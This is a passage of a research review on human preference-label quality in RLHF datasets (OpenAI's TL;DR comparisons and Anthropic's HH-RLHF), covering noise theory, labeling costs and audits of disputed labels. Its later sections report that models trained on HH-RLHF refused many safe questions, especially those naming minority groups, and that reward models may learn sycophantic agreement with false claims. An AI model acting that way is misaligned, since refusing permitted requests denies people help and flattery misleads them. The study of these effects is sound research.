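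The general readers agreed with each other barely more often than chance, but overall they clearly preferred the AI passages. A reward model could learn that preference from enough labels, even though each label carries little information.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division in how people judge stories. One group, mostly general readers, cared more about accessible and varied language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about style and how a story developed its themes. The groups have different ideas of good writing, so it would be wrong to treat all of the general readers' choices as mistakes.

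Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed that good writers are also good readers, which is close to the conjecture behind Anthropic's choice of workers. Their results offer some support for that conjecture, because the trained writers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. But people who had completed a demanding writing program differ from workers whose chats had impressed a researcher. The trained writers had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own, they may have favored writing like theirs.

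The difference between the groups also affects how to interpret another Anthropic result. Its crowdworkers preferred replies from one of its best models to replies by professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against overinterpreting this, and a panel of trained writers might well have preferred the professional writers' replies.

Untrained people can do well when the question is narrower and several of them vote. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers who had taken a 50-item qualification test labeled TikTok content for hate speech. An expert who could not see their labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Anthropic usually had only one label per comparison, so it could not take a majority vote.

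Clear instructions don't always make crowdworkers agree with other coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave crowdworkers 20 texts and the same written rules that other human coders had used. The crowdworkers agreed with those coders less often than language models did, on both easier and harder tasks. Neither of these studies involved choosing between two outputs, so they are only a rough guide to preference labels.

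### Training models on different kinds of labels

Experiments that train reward models on different kinds of labels would help most. Expert labels seemed to make a large difference in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). The researchers trained reward models to predict scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. In biology, their model correctly picked which of two items a scientist had rated higher in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best general-purpose reward model they tested scored between 49% and 55% on the full set of ratings, where guessing gives 50%. The specialized models also predicted scientists' ratings better than other people did.

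Only the specialized models had trained on the same kind of question as the test, so the gap shouldn't all be credited to expertise. A general-purpose model trained on students' ratings of the same items might have closed part of it. The study does show that a general-purpose reward model can be nearly useless for predicting experts' judgments in their own field.

Careful selection may also matter more now than it did in 2022. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already often judge better than non-experts, so only the best human labels can improve them further. OpenAI and Anthropic started with much weaker models, which could still learn a lot from ordinary workers.

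MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of model outputs, would allow a more direct comparison. Two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject judged each pair, so researchers could train one reward model on the crowdworkers' labels and another on the experts'. *ResponseRank* used MultiPref for a different purpose, training on one randomly chosen label per pair and testing its models against the majority view. A fair comparison of the two groups would need a different test, such as checking facts or asking the people who wrote the prompts, because the majority view could include mistakes that both groups make.

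## How many noisy labels replace a careful one

Anthropic hoped that a large, varied and lightly checked dataset would be as useful for the money as a smaller, carefully validated one. If labelers' mistakes are random, learning theory and the reported agreement rates imply that it takes roughly four Anthropic labels to replace one of OpenAI's. Anthropic collected only about 2.5 times as many labels as OpenAI, but this shortfall might have lowered its preference model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, because extra labels add little once a dataset is large. However, more labels don't correct mistakes that many workers share.

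### Random mistakes and the square law

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how many examples a learner needs when some of the labels are wrong. Their example is a customs official learning to recognize smugglers on sight. During training the official searches every traveler, but sometimes misses a hidden stash or catches an innocent person whose luggage someone else has used. Angluin and Laird assume that the mistakes are independent and that each label is wrong with the same probability e, which is below one half.

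Suppose the official considers a rule that misjudges a share d of travelers. The rule conflicts with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

conflict rate = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

A perfect rule has d = 0, so it conflicts with the labels at rate e. The flawed rule's conflict rate is higher by d(1 − 2e), compared with d if the labels were perfect. Random mistakes therefore multiply the difference between the rules by (1 − 2e) but leave them in the same order.

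The official needs enough examples for this difference to stand out from chance variation. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples. The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves a version of the result with explicit constants. If there are N candidate rules, the one with the fewest conflicts will have a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of examples m satisfies

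m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2e)²]

In Angluin and Laird's example, an official will accept a rule with an error rate of up to 20% and wants to be 98% sure of finding one. With 1,000 candidate rules, about 1,970 labeled travelers are enough if 23% of the labels are wrong, and about 8,520 if 37% are wrong. A reward model can learn any of far more than 1,000 rules, so these totals don't apply to RLHF. The ratio between them, 4.3, depends only on the two rates of wrong labels.

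### The exchange rate between the two datasets

OpenAI's labelers disagreed with its researchers on 23% of comparisons and Anthropic's workers disagreed with its researchers on 37%. If the researchers' choices are the right answers, (1 − 2e) equals the chance-corrected agreement, and one OpenAI label is worth

(0.54 / 0.26)² ≈ 4.3 Anthropic labels

Anthropic's roughly 162,000 comparisons would then be worth about 38,000 of OpenAI's, fewer than the 64,832 in the TL;DR comparisons. But squaring makes the result very sensitive to the agreement rates:

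| OpenAI agreement | Anthropic agreement | Anthropic labels per OpenAI label | Value of Anthropic's dataset in OpenAI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 63% | 4.3 | 38,000 |
| 73% (estimate for the training data) | 63% | 3.1 | 52,000 |
| 77% | 68% (top of the 95% range) | 2.3 | 72,000 |
| 77% | 58% (bottom of the range) | 11.4 | 14,000 |

Having 38,000 labels instead of 64,832 would also lower accuracy by only about 0.9 percentage points, based on the gain of about 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues found between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. If the errors were random, it was reasonable for them to hope for a comparable return.

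The calculation is only as reliable as the two agreement rates, which come from different tasks. Bai and colleagues also considered the sample behind Anthropic's rate unrepresentative. If Anthropic's researchers also agreed with each other only 63% of the time, the exchange rate would fall to about 2.4, and Anthropic's dataset would be worth slightly more than OpenAI's. On the other hand, a general assistant has more to learn than a summarizer of Reddit posts, so it may need more labels of any quality.

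The assumption of equal error rates is also unrealistic, because some comparisons are harder than others. Diochnos describes a more realistic model called Massart noise, in which each item has its own error rate, always below one half. Learning is still possible, but the guarantee depends on the hardest items rather than the average.

Suppose two teams are both right 75% of the time. The first is right on 75% of both easy and hard comparisons, while the second is right on 99% of the easy half and 51% of the hard half. On the hard half, the second team would need (0.50 / 0.02)² = 625 times as many labels as the first. An overall agreement rate would not reveal this difference.

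### What the same money buys

At an exchange rate of 4.3, a careful label is the better buy if it costs less than 4.3 times as much as a quick one. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human label costs $1.30. That figure is the cost of Anthropic's red-teaming workers, at least $60,000, divided by the number of attacks. But each attack was a whole conversation, and Anthropic's conversations typically contained about four comparisons, so the cost per comparison may have been closer to 30 or 40 cents.

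Prices can vary this much within a single project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. OpenAI also spent researchers' time on instructions and training. Much of that work is the same for 10,000 labels as for 100,000, so careful preparation makes more sense for large projects.

Banerjee and colleagues compared several datasets at equal cost, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, was the best of the human datasets for helpfulness. SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, was the worst and eventually left every model worse than before training. HH-RLHF ranked between them, even though the test prompts came from HH-RLHF. The researchers assumed the same price for every human label, so each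 budget bought the same number of labels from each human dataset. The datasets also differed in the text being labeled. SHP contains forum comments instead of assistant replies, and HelpSteer3 is newer, so its replies probably came from better models.

The same experiment included labels from an AI judge, at about one cent per helpfulness comparison. Models trained on these labels improved quickly over the first few hundred dollars of spending, then stopped improving, and one got worse. The share of its replies that the AI judge used for evaluation preferred to the reference replies fell from 88% to 79% when the budget reached $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues think later examples added little new information because all the training examples came from one small model and one judge. On helpfulness, human labels overtook AI labels for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000.

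### New comparisons or repeated ones

A company can use its labels on new comparisons or ask several people about the same one. In 2020, OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, even though a vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

The square law suggests this was the right choice. After correcting for chance, the improvement is from 0.44 to 0.54, and (0.54 / 0.44)² is about 1.5. Three labels on the same comparison are therefore worth about as much as 1.5 labels on different comparisons. At 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling, tripling the number of comparisons would add about 1.7 points, and tripling the labels on each existing comparison would add about 0.65.

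As long as mistakes are random, a majority vote of three labels is worth less than three single labels at any level of accuracy. If a single label has a chance-corrected accuracy of s, the majority of three has (3s − s³)/2. By the square law, the vote is worth [(3 − s²)/2]² single labels. This is nearly 2.25 when labelers are barely better than guessing, and falls to 1 when they are always right.

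OpenAI also had 123,169 Reddit posts left after filtering, and its models could write as many summaries as it wanted. Having several labelers judge the same comparison would have saved them little time, because each would still have had to read the post. Repeated labels make more sense when prompts are scarce or when each answer matters, as in a final evaluation.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reach a similar conclusion for labeling in general. They show that with a fixed budget and unlimited examples, it is better to label many examples once each if workers' quality is above a threshold. They also estimate each worker's quality without repeated labels. Their algorithm trains a model on everyone's labels, checks how often each worker disagrees with it, and uses the results to retrain the model.

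Anthropic could have tried something similar with its preference model. But workers who asked difficult questions would probably have received lower scores, as they did in peer review. The method would also have penalized a worker who rejected invented links if most other workers rewarded those links.

A third option is to show labelers more outputs for each prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends this when human labels are the main constraint. Picking the best of a larger set takes labelers more effort, but it makes each comparison more informative. The paper recommends smaller sets and more comparisons when an AI judge makes labels cheap.

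### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can test the theory by deliberately corrupting a dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of the comparisons in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models on the altered data. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

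| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues describe all four datasets as extremely resistant to noise, which roughly matches the theory. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the signal to 0.4 of its original strength. That is like cutting the dataset to about a sixth of its size, and accuracy often depends only weakly on dataset size. In a separate test, reward models reached 95% of their full accuracy with only 10–25% of HH-RLHF.

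Percentages of the best accuracy make the losses look smaller than they are. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would keep 71% of it. A model that keeps 90% would fall to 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. One that keeps 78.9%, as Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, would fall to 55%.

HH-RLHF had the lowest figure for three of the four starting models, possibly because its labels were already noisy. Random flips compound existing errors. If labels matched researchers' judgments 63% of the time, flipping 30% of them at random would reduce the match rate to about 55% (0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3 ≈ 0.55).

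The reward models' confidence fell more clearly than their accuracy, because randomly flipped labels narrow the score gaps but tend to leave the ranking intact. Predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as the noise increased, sooner for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets.

Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more noise to begin with. But they also found that the two replies in its comparisons were often very similar, which would give a careful labeler less reason to strongly prefer one. Either could explain the low confidence.

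Smaller gaps between scores matter because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, not just their order. If the company keeps the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, training will change the language model less when the gaps are smaller. The company can compensate by lowering the penalty, so random noise is fairly harmless if the ranking remains correct.

Other training methods seem less tolerant of noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested DPO and SimPO, which train a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. It flipped some of the labels, with the chance of a flip depending on features such as length. Response quality dropped quickly as more labels were flipped. It dropped much less with a version of DPO that estimated which labels were likely to be wrong.

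### Checking labelers is expensive too

Noise also makes it harder to identify careless annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* considers an annotator who judges some comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. For three of the four preference datasets it examined, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to distinguish a fully careful annotator from a somewhat careless one. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows how people in general would divide on each pair. An annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week would need several hundred checked every week, so the company might as well have the expert do the labeling.

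In practice, a company would usually count how often the annotator agrees with the expert. In the paper's model this rate is

agreement = 1/2 + kc/2

where k is the chance-corrected agreement between the expert and a fully careful annotator. Suppose that fully careful workers would agree with researchers at the rates the companies reported. The table shows how many checks it would take to tell a fully careful worker from one who is careful only 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

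| Comparison with | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI researcher | 77% | 71.6% | About 700 |
| An Anthropic researcher | 63% | 60.4% | About 3,800 |
| The worker's own earlier label | 95% | 86% | About 110 |

Anthropic's most prolific workers made an average of roughly 6,500 comparisons each, so its researchers would have had to check more than half of each worker's comparisons. This is a stronger argument against agreement scores than Anthropic's own, because it applies even when everyone judges the same fixed set of replies. Catching a worker who guesses every time is much easier and would take about 155 checks at Anthropic and 32 at OpenAI.

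The last row uses the method that *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends, which is to show workers some comparisons twice. It assumes that a fully careful worker repeats the same choice 95% of the time. The method is cheap because it doesn't require an expert.

The paper also compares two ways of using the results to set pay, a bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the score. In both cases, the company does worse than if it could observe workers' care directly, but more checks reduce the loss. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to about a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% with a pass-or-fail bonus.

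Like any consistency test, this one cannot detect a consistent bias. The simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) includes an extreme example, a "biased teacher" that scores every item by a slightly wrong standard and makes no random errors. More labels from this teacher would only reproduce the wrong standard more exactly.

### When more labels make the result worse

A small share of errors can do a lot of damage if they all concern the same thing. Diochnos presents a proof of this, based on a result by Kearns and Li, in which an adversary replaces some of the training examples. Suppose 10% of comparisons include a made-up link, and the adversary replaces 9.1% of all examples with link comparisons that have the wrong label. Right and wrong labels for links are then equally common, so no amount of data can show which are right. If 9.1% of labels were wrong at random, the learner would need only about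 50% more data.

Workers with a shared bias can have a similar effect to adversaries. Suppose they choose the better reply 63% of the time on ordinary comparisons but only 40% of the time when the worse reply has a made-up link. The table shows how often a majority of them would be right.

| Labels on the same question | Ordinary comparison | Comparison with a made-up link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 40% |
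| 11 | 82% | 25% |
| 101 | More than 99% | 2% |

A reward model that learns from many comparisons of the same kind follows a similar pattern.

Made-up links would be hard to detect from the overall agreement rate. If one comparison in ten had a made-up link, the workers would be right 60.7% of the time instead of 63%. In a sample of 320, a difference that small could easily be chance.

A few careful labels on the comparisons that workers often get wrong would help more than a larger dataset. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 comparisons with made-up links and added more, labeled by workers who clicked every link and chose correctly 90% of the time. After about 250 additions, most of the labels on such comparisons would be correct.

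## What later researchers found in the released data

AI judges disagree with about 15% to 27% of the labels in HH-RLHF, depending on the judge and on what counts as a mistake. The judges also often disagree with one another, so these figures aren't error rates. There is firmer evidence that around four in ten of the replies labeled as the less harmful option in HH-RLHF were still harmful, and that Anthropic's workers slightly favored longer and more agreeable replies. There is much less evidence about OpenAI's labels.

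### What outsiders can check

Each TL;DR comparison OpenAI released includes the post, both summaries, the labeler's choice and an anonymous code for the labeler. Some also include a confidence rating. Outsiders can therefore look for labelers with unusual habits, or count how often two labelers agreed on the same pair.

Each comparison in HH-RLHF contains only the text of two conversations, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". It doesn't include who made the choice or how strong the preference was. Workers normally judged only their own conversations, so there are few repeated judgments to compare, and an outsider who doubts a label has to get a new judgment.

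OpenAI does not appear to have released the InstructGPT comparisons, most of which used prompts from its customers, so nobody outside the company can audit the labels from its most carefully screened team.

Researchers have also studied HH-RLHF unusually closely. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) count more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it. Closer study finds more errors, so a long list of known problems in HH-RLHF is not evidence that its labels are worse than OpenAI's.

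### One pair, three possible problems

Critics of preference data often run together three different problems: a label can be wrong, a pair can have no clear winner, or the worker can have followed a standard that the critic rejects. A real pair from HH-RLHF, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give as an example of an ambiguous preference, could have any of them. A worker asked for help setting up an outdoor running routine to get in shape. The two replies were:

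- Chosen: "What kind of running are you interested in?"
- Rejected: "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

The label may be wrong by the worker's own standard. She may have preferred the friendlier reply that began with "Sure" and clicked the other by accident. Showing her the pair again would help settle whether she did, and if so, swapping the labels would correct the error.

In one HH-RLHF pair, perhaps neither reply is better. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, and on average these scored the chosen reply only 0.0027 higher than the rejected one, which corresponds to a 50.1% chance that a worker would prefer it. The gap had a standard deviation of 0.22 across models, so some probably scored the chosen reply higher and others the rejected one. Swapping the labels would not help, and it would make more sense to drop the pair or train the reward model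 to treat it as a tie.

The worker may instead have judged carefully by a standard that the auditor doesn't share. Someone who wanted an actual running plan would call both replies unhelpful, much as Anthropic, in its longer instructions, criticized an assistant for asking about a cat and dog before offering any advice. By this standard, the pair needs a better reply, which relabeling can't provide.

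If the rejected reply had instead been a simple plan, such as three short runs a week, an auditor might well have marked the worker's choice as an error, but the worker might have insisted that a good coach asks questions first.

### How many labels AI judges dispute

Wang and colleagues scored the whole training set with their ten reward models, which had trained on the same pairs in different orders. For about 25% of the pairs, the rejected reply had a higher average score across the models, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

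These reward models learned what "better" meant from the workers, so they mostly flag choices that differ from the workers' usual pattern. A flagged choice may be a mistake or a good judgment that few other workers shared.

To check the results, the researchers had GPT-4 judge the validation pairs, which they had sorted by the reward models' average score gap. GPT-4 agreed with the worker on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly favored the worker's choice, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 where the models most strongly favored the other response. The low agreement on this last group is fairly good evidence that many of its labels are wrong, because GPT-4 did not learn to judge from these ten reward models. The results also suggest that most pairs with gaps near zero are close calls.

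Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two lowest-scoring tenths did worse than guessing, and swapping the labels in those tenths improved the results. Models trained on the next two tenths learned almost nothing, with accuracy close to 50%. By this measure, about a fifth of the pairs had misleading labels, and in another fifth neither response was clearly better.

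Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, relied on GPT-4 alone. They gave it each conversation with both replies and asked it four times which was better. If it picked the worker's choice at least three times, they counted the label as "same". The paper repeats this definition for "opposite" by mistake, but it must mean that GPT-4 picked the other reply at least three times. They called even splits "vague". They also removed pairs in which the replies were identical, one was empty, or the chosen reply was toxic.

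| Category | Training pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| Opposite | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| Vague | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| Toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
| Identical replies | 548 | 0.7% |
| Empty reply | 54 | 0.1% |

The counts add up to 76,256, less than half of the full training set. This subset probably contained little red-teaming data, because so few of its pairs were toxic.

The vague category is much smaller than the fifth of pairs that Wang and colleagues found uninformative. A model with a slight preference will often repeat it, so asking one model the same question four times is not like asking four people. Many of the "opposite" pairs could therefore be close calls that GPT-4 judged consistently.

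GPT-4 also had to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the workers judged one or the other. In the published prompt, the worker's preferred reply always comes first. If the researchers kept that order, any bias toward the first reply would have inflated GPT-4's measured agreement with the workers.

The third and most recent audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), used AI at two stages. For each pair, the researchers found 15 similar conversations. They used a language model to estimate the probability of the worker's choice, then repeated the estimate after showing the model one of the similar conversations and its label. They flagged the pair if these examples raised or lowered the probability unusually much. A sharp fall meant that the label conflicted with workers' labels on similar conversations, while a sharp rise usually meant that the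 model had given the label a very low probability to begin with.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the similar conversation that contradicted it most. The researchers instructed it to report only objectively wrong labels and ignore toss-ups. In the training set, Gemini reported the label as wrong for 32.4% of the flagged pairs and 14.9% of a random sample. In the test set, the rates were 31.5% and 18.4%.

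The three audits give different totals partly because they asked different questions:

| Audit | Judge | When a label counted as disputed | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on the workers' choices | The rejected reply scored higher on average | About 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4, asked four times | It picked the rejected reply at least three times | 27% |
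| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The label was objectively wrong | 15–18% of random pairs |

Even the last estimate may be too high. Gemini was given each random pair alongside the neighbor that contradicted it most, which might have made the model more likely to find a fault.

### Whether better replies were harder to judge

Liu and colleagues' results for the separate test sets are relevant to Anthropic's argument that workers' choices get harder as the models improve. The table leaves out pairs that were vague, toxic, identical or empty.

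| Test set | Same | Opposite | GPT-4 agreed with the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, base | 1,706 | 539 | 76% |
| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 1,764 | 827 | 68% |
| Helpfulness, online | 584 | 479 | 55% |
| Harmlessness, base | 799 | 485 | 62% |

On helpfulness, GPT-4 agreed with workers less often in each later batch, which supports the argument.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Anthropic's preference model predicted 67% of workers' choices on online data. If those choices had been mostly random, no model could have predicted them that well. The workers seem to have followed a pattern that GPT-4 didn't share, though the figures can't show whether the pattern was a bad habit or a reasonable preference.

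### Whether the disputed labels are wrong

A few labels are hard to defend. In one conversation that Song and colleagues reproduce, a user who has had a few drinks says he thinks he is fine to drive. The rejected reply tells him not to drive if he feels drunk, and suggests a bus or an Uber. The chosen reply suggests that he test himself by trying to drive.

If this conversation came from red-teaming, where workers had to click the more harmful reply, the worker may have clicked the safer one by mistake.

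Most disputed labels are less clear. Song and colleagues had Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the label was wrong in 448 flagged cases from the test set. Any two of the models agreed on 60–68% of the cases and all three agreed on 48%, which implies that two models agreed about 65% of the time on average. Gemini marked 38% of the labels as wrong, Llama 35% and Claude 25%, so chance alone would produce about 56% agreement between two models. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

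Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to strictness, meaning how sure each model had to be before it called a label wrong. Strictness can't be the main reason, because if Claude had only been stricter than Gemini, it would have reported a subset of the cases Gemini reported, and the two would have agreed 87% of the time. The models must often have disagreed about which labels were wrong. These were unusual cases, however, so the models might agree more often on ordinary pairs.

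The researchers also asked three models which reply they preferred. The models disagreed with the workers' labels on 35–39% of the full test set, 73–83% of the 191 labels that Gemini had called wrong, and 53–61% of the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared. These rates seem to support Gemini's verdicts only in part, because the first stage had selected many labels that a language model found surprising, and other language models were likely to dispute those too.

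Song and colleagues got better evidence by training a model on the full dataset and checking which labels it learned. Late in training, the model's preference matched the worker's choice on 71% of a sample of unflagged pairs, but on only 41% of the pairs whose labels Gemini had flagged as wrong. The model had learned the opposite of many flagged labels, so those labels probably conflict with the rest of the workers' choices. Such a conflict does not by itself make a label wrong, but Gemini had also flagged these labels.

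Correcting these labels made little difference. The researchers swapped 2,890 training labels and deleted 974 pairs, together about 2.4% of the data. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.5% to 69.0% in one run, but another run with an earlier version of the training software reached only 68.6%. Gains were clearer on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, where average accuracy rose from 68.3% to 71.9% across five repetitions that restarted partway through training. These small effects are unsurprising because reward models tolerated randomly flipped labels well in other experiments.

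Liu and colleagues also reported better models after cleaning, but they measured the improvement with Starling-34B, a reward model from a project that used AI feedback. A model trained on GPT-4's choices might score higher on Starling-34B simply because the two AI systems rate similar responses highly.

The same problem affects all three audits. Each measures how often a new judge agrees with the workers, but the new judge also applies its own standard, so a disagreement may reflect a difference of opinion rather than a worker's mistake. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with workers on about 37% of a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, a higher rate than any of the AI judges had on a broad one. Separating mistakes from differences of opinion would require showing a random sample of pairs to several people, ideally including the workers who wrote the conversations, and asking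 them to explain their choices.

### When the less harmful reply is still harmful

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the harmlessness data by hand. They sorted 4,200 randomly chosen conversations by whether the reply marked as less harmful was acceptable in itself, without questioning the workers' ideas about harm:

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
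- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The reply did no harm because the model failed. For example, it repeated the question, produced nonsense or said it didn't understand.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The assistant answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority group.

Only one author labeled each conversation, so the percentages depend on individual judgment. Liu and colleagues provide some support for them. They removed 39% of the pairs in the harmlessness test set because the chosen reply was toxic.

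This doesn't mean that 44% of the labels were wrong. If one reply insults a minority group and the other also calls for violence, a careful worker will correctly mark the second as more harmful, which makes the first the "chosen" reply. OpenAI's screening test wouldn't have helped, because someone who agreed perfectly with the researchers would have made the same choice. The problem was the replies workers had to choose from, nearly all of which came from Anthropic's starting model.

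Chehbouni and colleagues tested what models learn from this data. They trained three older models directly on the comparisons and asked them safe and unsafe questions. When they used only the helpfulness data, the models refused less than 2% of either kind. With the full dataset, refusals rose sharply:

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 34% | 61% |
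| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 16% | 44% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 26% | 63% |

The models became safer partly by copying failed replies from the data. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. Many of these outputs were replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals in the table were probably confused answers.

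The workers' own messages also led some models to refuse safe questions about certain groups. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming conversations, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness data. After training on both datasets, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those about older people. When the researchers removed every conversation that contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe questions fell from 34% to 23% and OPT's from 26% to 21%, while Pythia's hardly changed.

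A model could learn this association even if every label were correct, so checking labels against researchers' answers would not reveal it. Someone reading the workers' messages could notice it only by looking at many conversations together. It resulted from letting workers decide what to attack, since many thought first of racist language. Others interpreted "harmful" very loosely, and one red-teaming message asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

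### What Anthropic's workers tended to prefer

Disputed labels are more of a concern if they lean in one direction than if they are random. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each of 15,000 helpfulness pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features.

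The model predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it hadn't seen, about as many as Anthropic's largest preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but workers also favored truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. A reward model could still learn a preference that small from tens of thousands of comparisons.

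But agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used Gemini 3 Flash to grade 18,060 HH-RLHF pairs in which the user had made at least one claim. The chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. In the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable.

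The difference depended on what the user had said:

| User's claim | Chosen reply more agreeable, minus less agreeable |
|---|---|
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 points |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 |

Workers favored agreement with the user most when the user was right or the question was open, and only slightly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, the difference for invalid moral and personal claims was 23.4 points. Anthropic's workers look fairly good by comparison, although the two datasets contain different questions and models.

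These results make it less likely that Anthropic's workers simply rewarded flattery. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model trained on many examples in which the user is right may learn that agreement is generally good. It could then reward agreement with false claims, even if workers rarely did.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an automatic method to find preferences without deciding in advance what to look for. They report that HH-RLHF's workers disliked informality and jokes, which Reddit users liked. This is a systematic preference rather than an error, since someone asking about a tax form may not want the joke that someone posting on Reddit often does.

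In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied which human values appear in the data. They labeled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand and trained a classifier on the results. Practical information and general knowledge dominated, and justice and rights was the rarest of seven categories. The values mostly reflect what people talked about and show little about the workers' judgment, because the chosen and rejected replies had almost the same mix. The classifier assigned 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones to its largest category, wisdom and knowledge.

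### Length and the TL;DR comparisons

Researchers seem to have re-examined the TL;DR comparisons much less often, but they have compared the two datasets on length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report these lengths, which appear to be in tokens (words or parts of words):

| Dataset | Chosen, mean | Rejected, mean | Chosen, median | Rejected, median |
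|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| TL;DR comparisons | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

Both groups of workers preferred longer text. The preference was stronger among OpenAI's labelers by the mean (8% compared with 5%) but stronger among Anthropic's crowdworkers by the median (12% compared with 6%). OpenAI's training and monitoring therefore did not clearly produce a smaller preference for length.

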